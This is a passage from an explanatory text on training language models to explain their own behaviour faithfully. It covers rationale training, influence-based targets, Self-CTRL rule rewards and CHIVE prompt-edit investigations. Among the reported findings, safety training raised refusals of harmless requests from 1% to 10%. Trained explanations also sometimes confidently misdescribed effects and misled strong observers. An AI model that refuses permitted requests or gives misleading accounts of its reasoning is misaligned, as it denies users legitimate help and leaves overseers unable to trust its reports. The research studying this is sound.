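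Even when a highlighted word is correct and the generator mentions it, the explanation may not say how the word affected the prediction. Wang and Atanasova use the absolute values of the attribution scores, so a word that counted strongly against the answer can appear on the list beside words that supported it. Their test doesn't check whether the explanation describes the word's effect correctly, because it only searches for the inserted word. In the earlier example, inserting "greyish" before "building" changed Qwen's prediction from neutral to entailment, but an explanation that "the greyish building is irrelevant" would still pass the test.

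Pairs of words or phrases are a little more informative because they show which parts of the input the model may have compared. CLUE also labels each pair as agreeing or conflicting, which gives the generator a relation to describe. The explanation could still misstate what the model did with that relation.

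## Replacing human explanations with records of a language model's own behaviour

G-TEx takes its highlights from a trained classifier, but its wording still comes from people who could not know why the classifier chose a label. An experimenter can find part of the reason by changing the input and rerunning the model. Since late 2025, several groups have used the results of such experiments as training targets to teach a language model to report what its own outputs depend on.

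### What human-style rationales still contribute

Much of the current training on rationales is meant to improve a model's answers rather than to explain them. The model writes a rationale and then the answer, with the question still in its input. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on answers alone. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with 20,000 examples for each. They had GPT-3.5 write the rationales because human ones would have cost too much, and kept only those that led to the correct answer.

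Accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four sets of maths problems but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with a blank sequence of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training, so the content of the rationales had caused the drop. They also read 100 cases in which the rationale-trained model was wrong and the answer-only model was right. The reasoning was illogical or missed the point in 75 cases and only restated the question in 23, while the answer contradicted the reasoning in just two. In one case, the model had to categorise a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference. It reasoned about the company's business decisions and answered "business", but the correct category was science and technology.

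Rationales did more for reliability. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. They then sorted the *N* predictions into ten bins $B_m$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

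Calibration error was lower with rationales on 12 tasks. On the five tasks that improved most, it averaged 0.506 after answer-only training and 0.059 after training with rationales. Gains in calibration had a correlation of 0.97 with gains in accuracy, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the tasks. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, its confidence is always 1 and its calibration error equals its error rate, so improving accuracy also improves calibration.

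Human explanations help even less when they appear in a prompt's examples. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four language models six solved examples before each question, with or without explanations. The table shows average accuracy on the two datasets that have human explanations.

| Explanations in the prompt | ECQA (%) | e-SNLI (%) |
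|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 72.4 |
| Written by people | 77.3 | 72.6 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| Written by o3-mini | 78.0 | 60.8 |
| Written by the model being tested | 75.3 | 71.1 |

Human explanations made no clear difference on either dataset, since scores with them varied by 3 to 4 points between runs. On another task, detecting sarcasm, explanations by o3-mini raised accuracy from 58.7% to 81.4%, but there were no human explanations to compare them with. Even the explanations that the tested models wrote did not explain their own decisions. The examples were questions that the model had got wrong, and Dhaini and colleagues had it explain the correct answer instead of its mistake.

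They also swapped the human explanations among the examples, so that each was paired with a different question. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points on e-SNLI compared with a set of correctly matched examples, but it did not fall on ECQA, so the models can hardly have been using the question-specific information in the ECQA explanations.

### Targets built from the most influential word

To make a training target from a model's behaviour, one can delete each word in turn and keep the one that matters most. This is what Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. If $\hat y$ is the model's prediction for the text *x*, the influence of a word *w* is

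$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w})$$

where $x_{-w}$ is the text with "[REDACTED]" in place of the word. For "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". Doi and colleagues turned this word into three styles of explanation:

- The attribution style names the word: "hate".
- The redaction style repeats the text with the word blanked out.
- The counterfactual style replaces the word so that the prediction should change: "I love waking up early."

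They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-following version of Llama 2. Each model was trained on 50,000 of these explanations, plus 10,000 of its original training examples to limit forgetting. They used the ordinary explanation loss, computed only on the explanation and conditioned on the model's own prediction. The tasks were classifying tweets by sentiment (Sentiment140), natural language inference (SNLI), and classifying news headlines by topic (AGNews).

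An explanation passes the test if the edit it describes changes the model's prediction. The table shows the percentage of the 13-billion-parameter model's explanations that passed before and after training.

| Style | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redaction | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Counterfactual | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

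As a control, Doi and colleagues trained the same model on correct labels without explanations. No pass rate rose by more than 1.8 points, and most fell.

Blanking out the most influential word changed the original model's prediction for only 30.4% of a sample of tweets. For the rest, blanking out any other single word would not have changed it either, because there are only two possible labels. The trained model's pass rate of 25.5% is therefore fairly close to the limit for attribution on this task.

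The gains on AGNews are harder to trust. Attribution training lowered accuracy on that dataset by about 22 points, from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger model, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop. Predictions that have become erratic may be easier to change, which would raise the pass rate without improving the explanations. Blanking out random words in the trained model's inputs would have shown how much of the gain came from erratic predictions.

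Training in one style often helped in another. On Sentiment140, models trained only to name the word (attribution) also got better at blanking it out and at rewriting the sentence. Transfer between tasks was weaker. Attribution training on tweets raised the pass rate by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on AGNews, while the other two styles transferred poorly. The model trained to name "hate" and "can't" in tweets named "Iraq" and "Google" in headlines, so the models had not simply memorised a list of emotional words.

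### Explaining a model that has changed

Doi and colleagues computed their targets from the model before training it. Training then changed the model, so some targets no longer matched its behaviour. One might expect the trained model to keep describing how it behaved before training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model trained to describe its original behaviour often describes its current behaviour instead. They ask the model how its answer would change without a particular part of the prompt, called the cue. In one task, the cue is a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, such as "Hint: A". To write the training target, they run the original model with and without the hint and compare its answers. If it answers A with the hint and B without it, the target is a statement that the answer would change to B.

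The loss has two terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the explanation loss for a target *e* and a question *q* about the cue. The second term penalises the model when its ordinary answers drift from those of the original model, $p_0$. With λ = 1, this penalty reduces the drift but does not eliminate it.

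Suppose that after training the model's answer is B with or without the hint. A model that had only memorised its targets would still generate the explanation that removing the hint changes its answer from A to B, when an accurate explanation would be that the answer stays the same. Guo and colleagues therefore compared each explanation on held-out questions with the behaviour of both the original and the current model.

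The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the hint task (14,042 questions), on judging who was at fault in 24,966 stories from Reddit, and on requests it might refuse depending on the role described in the system prompt. Where the original and current models behaved differently, explanations fit the current model better 79% of the time for hints, 82% for stories and 63% for refusals. On the hint task, about 88% of explanations overall matched the current model and 78.5% matched the original. Without this training, even with examples in the prompt, the model's explanations matched its behaviour only 14% to 18% of the time across the three tasks.

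When Guo and colleagues removed the second term from the loss, the pattern reversed and the explanations fitted the original model better. They suspect the targets have to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour during training. To test this, they rewrote the targets at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the current model. The effect appeared when at least 70% of the targets agreed, and the explanations became inaccurate at 60% or below.

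Another result from Guo and colleagues does not fit this threshold well. They replaced all the targets with ones describing a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. The new targets agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but the explanations still described Qwen's current behaviour better than Llama's. Perhaps random errors do more harm than another model's consistent behaviour. Guo and colleagues also found evidence against their hypothesis when they varied the learning rate, and they describe their account as incomplete.

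The effect extended to behaviour that the model learned without explanations. The model was trained to answer nonsense questions on invented subjects, while the explanation targets covered only real questions. It then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how its answers to the nonsense questions would change, and with 79.8% accuracy for new nonsense questions. A model without the nonsense training could predict these answers only at chance level.

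### Rewarding rules that predict behaviour

The explanations so far follow a template or name a single word. Self-CTRL, which Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-CTRL*, rewards explanations in free text and needs no written targets. It asks a model a general question *q*, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and separately gives it a particular request *x* of that kind. A score φ then measures how well the explanation *e* fits the response *y*. The loss is

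$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(e, y)\,\big(\lambda \log p(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\log p(e \mid q)\big)\Big]$$

with φ held constant when computing the gradient, as in the REINFORCE method used for birds. With λ = 0, training changes the explanations to fit the behaviour. With λ = 1, it changes the behaviour to fit the explanations. In the 2020 observer game, an explanation could earn a good score by giving away the label of its own example. Here the model writes its explanation without seeing the request, which makes that impossible.

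Pres and colleagues first tried it on imaginary coins, where they could compute the score exactly. They trained a model to produce flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, but told it the probability for only 50. They then rewarded the model for stating a probability *b* under which its own flips were likely. For *h* heads in *n* flips, the score is

$$\phi = h \log b + (n-h)\log(1-b)$$

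If the model produces seven heads in ten flips, a stated probability of 0.7 for heads scores −6.11 and one of 0.5 scores −6.93. Training used 40 of the remaining coins and left ten for testing. On those ten, the stated probabilities accounted for 64% of the variation in the model's own flips, compared with 24% before training. A model given the true probabilities for all 90 other coins reached 62%.

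For refusals, the model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the training data were 756 requests that test its safety rules. No formula can score a rule written in sentences, so copies of the language model judged whether the response complied with the stated rule, each reasoning from a different ethical theory. Using opposed theories was meant to penalise vague rules, on which the copies would be more likely to disagree.

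A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then predicted whether Llama would refuse each of a fixed set of 400 new requests, with and without Llama's stated rules. Before training, the rules made the predictions slightly worse (a normalised gain of −9%). Training the explanations raised the gain to 81%. Gemini also wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its rules. Llama refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards. Rules that covered only the most extreme requests could also produce this second result, but they would not have helped much in predicting refusals in the fixed set.

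Training the behaviour instead reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard safety test from 15.0% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The rules became even less useful for prediction (−29%). Training the rules and the behaviour together gave a 66% gain in prediction, and 3.5% of harmful requests succeeded.

A model can also become consistent by becoming uninformative. In early attempts, it often stated that its principle was to "be safe" in every situation. Pres and colleagues prevented this with more specific questions, extra rewards and limits on drift. They warn that the method can still miss rare behaviours and may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words.

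### Learning from edits to real prompts

In the hint task, the experimenters plant the cue, so they know in advance what to ask about. Success there may not carry over to ordinary prompts. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training method that gained 35 points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

They instead look for unexpected behaviour in responses to real prompts. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating model changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error appeared in just one of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

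This automatic process is called CHIVE. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads a model's responses, picks out a surprising behaviour and tests up to 15 edits to the prompt. Each edit yields a claim that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. False claims are still plausible, because the investigator chose those edits as worth testing.

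In training, the model is given its own earlier response and a claim, and must answer yes or no. The loss is the usual label loss, with the verified answer as the gold label. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36,824 claims from investigations by Opus. To check that the gains didn't depend on a stronger investigator, Karvonen and colleagues also had the much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself, which produced 40,368 claims.

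Both models became much better at judging new claims, including claims from a different source of prompts. They also improved on planted hints, which were not in their training. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. On every set of new claims, the trained models' AUROC was within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts without training on these models.

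Training on the investigator's full written explanations, such as that the model misread the function because of its parameter names, worked less well. The larger model became better at attributing its answer to a planted hint (from 59% to 68% accuracy), but the smaller one did not improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the investigator's accounts as ground truth, because running an edit verifies its effect but not the explanation that connects the edits.

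### Explanations without this training

Even without such training, a language model's explanations can be somewhat informative about its own behaviour, but how much they help observers varies greatly by subject. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the normalised gain was 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes and 6.0% for choosing whom a car should hit.

In predictions of income, changing the person's race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing their level of education made such explanations roughly one and a half times as common. The researchers think that the models have difficulty describing how they use the most relevant facts, and that most failures are not attempts to hide bias.

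People benefit less from these explanations than model observers do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that were variations on an earlier one. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanation of its earlier answer and 63.4% with it, a difference within the sampling error for 700 predictions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They always predicted first without the explanation, so some of the increase in confidence may come from seeing the question twice.

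One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

When language models replaced the volunteers as judges, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weaker one. These judges could decline to guess if they thought they couldn't infer the answer. The weaker one scored only 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question before it saw explanations, so much of its gain may come from guessing more often. Self-CTRL's results also rely on a model as the observer, and it isn't clear that people would gain as much from its rules.

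### Self-prediction and self-knowledge

A model could predict its own behaviour as an outsider would, from general knowledge and past examples. To show that it does more than this, it has to predict its behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. Researchers call this advantage privileged access.

Results conflict on whether a model explains its own behaviour better than another model can. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' own explanations were slightly more useful than substitutes from other models. Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the model that had changed during training. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points below the changed model's accuracy about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and found that each model predicted the other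 as well as the other predicted itself.

A difference between the tasks may explain this. In the hint task, the model has to state which answer it would give without the hint. It can find this out by answering the question again and ignoring the hint, and nobody else is as well placed to produce its answer. In the CHIVE task, it has to judge in one word whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs across many responses. Answering the edited prompt once would not show this, so the model may have to rely on general knowledge that an outsider also has.

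If this is right, the advantage in the hint task comes from repeating a computation rather than observing it. Guo and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they copied internal values between runs at many positions and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the model seems to use much of the same computation for both. Some overlap is expected because both tasks depend on the same question, and the correlation was still 0.53 for the model trained without the second loss term. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model has complete access to its internal computations.

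Access to a network's internal values does not guarantee a good explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate such values into words or labelled features. Its AUROC for predicting Gemma's behaviour was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. One tool's descriptions often included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

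Good self-prediction is still valuable because a model that correctly reports that removing a hint would change its answer has identified something the answer depended on. An imitation of a human rationale may not do this. But in both the hint task and the yes-or-no CHIVE task, the question already includes the possible cause, and the model only has to confirm or reject it. Finding the cause unprompted is harder, as the mixed results for written explanations show.

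### What is lost without human text

In the earlier example, a classifier labels the swing pair neutral because of a telltale word in the hypothesis. An experimenter could delete the premise, find that the label stays the same, and train the model to report this. No crowdworker would have written that the premise made no difference. But a record of how edits affect the label would never include the explanation that a child in a swing need not be the woman's daughter. That explanation requires knowledge of families, and readers need it to judge whether "neutral" is correct.

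The new targets, such as "hate", "yes" and "the response would change to B", are easy to check but, unlike human explanations, contain little about why a word or a hint should matter. Self-CTRL's rules are readable because the model had already learned to write from human text. The reward checks only whether the rules fit the model's behaviour, so a rule could predict every refusal and still give a poor reason for refusing.

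None of these four training methods uses human-written explanations as targets. G-TEx and the observer game combine human text with information from the model, but neither trains on the measured effects of changing an input.

A researcher could easily add a term for these effects to a loss on human rationales, but the two would sometimes conflict. For the swing pair, the rationale loss would reward the sentence about the daughter, while the added term would reward a report that the premise had no effect. A filter based on Wu and Mooney's might avoid this conflict. The researcher would change the words that each human rationale relies on, and keep the rationale as a target only if the model's prediction also changes. The remaining examples, in which the model's reasons differ most from a person's, would need explanations from another source.
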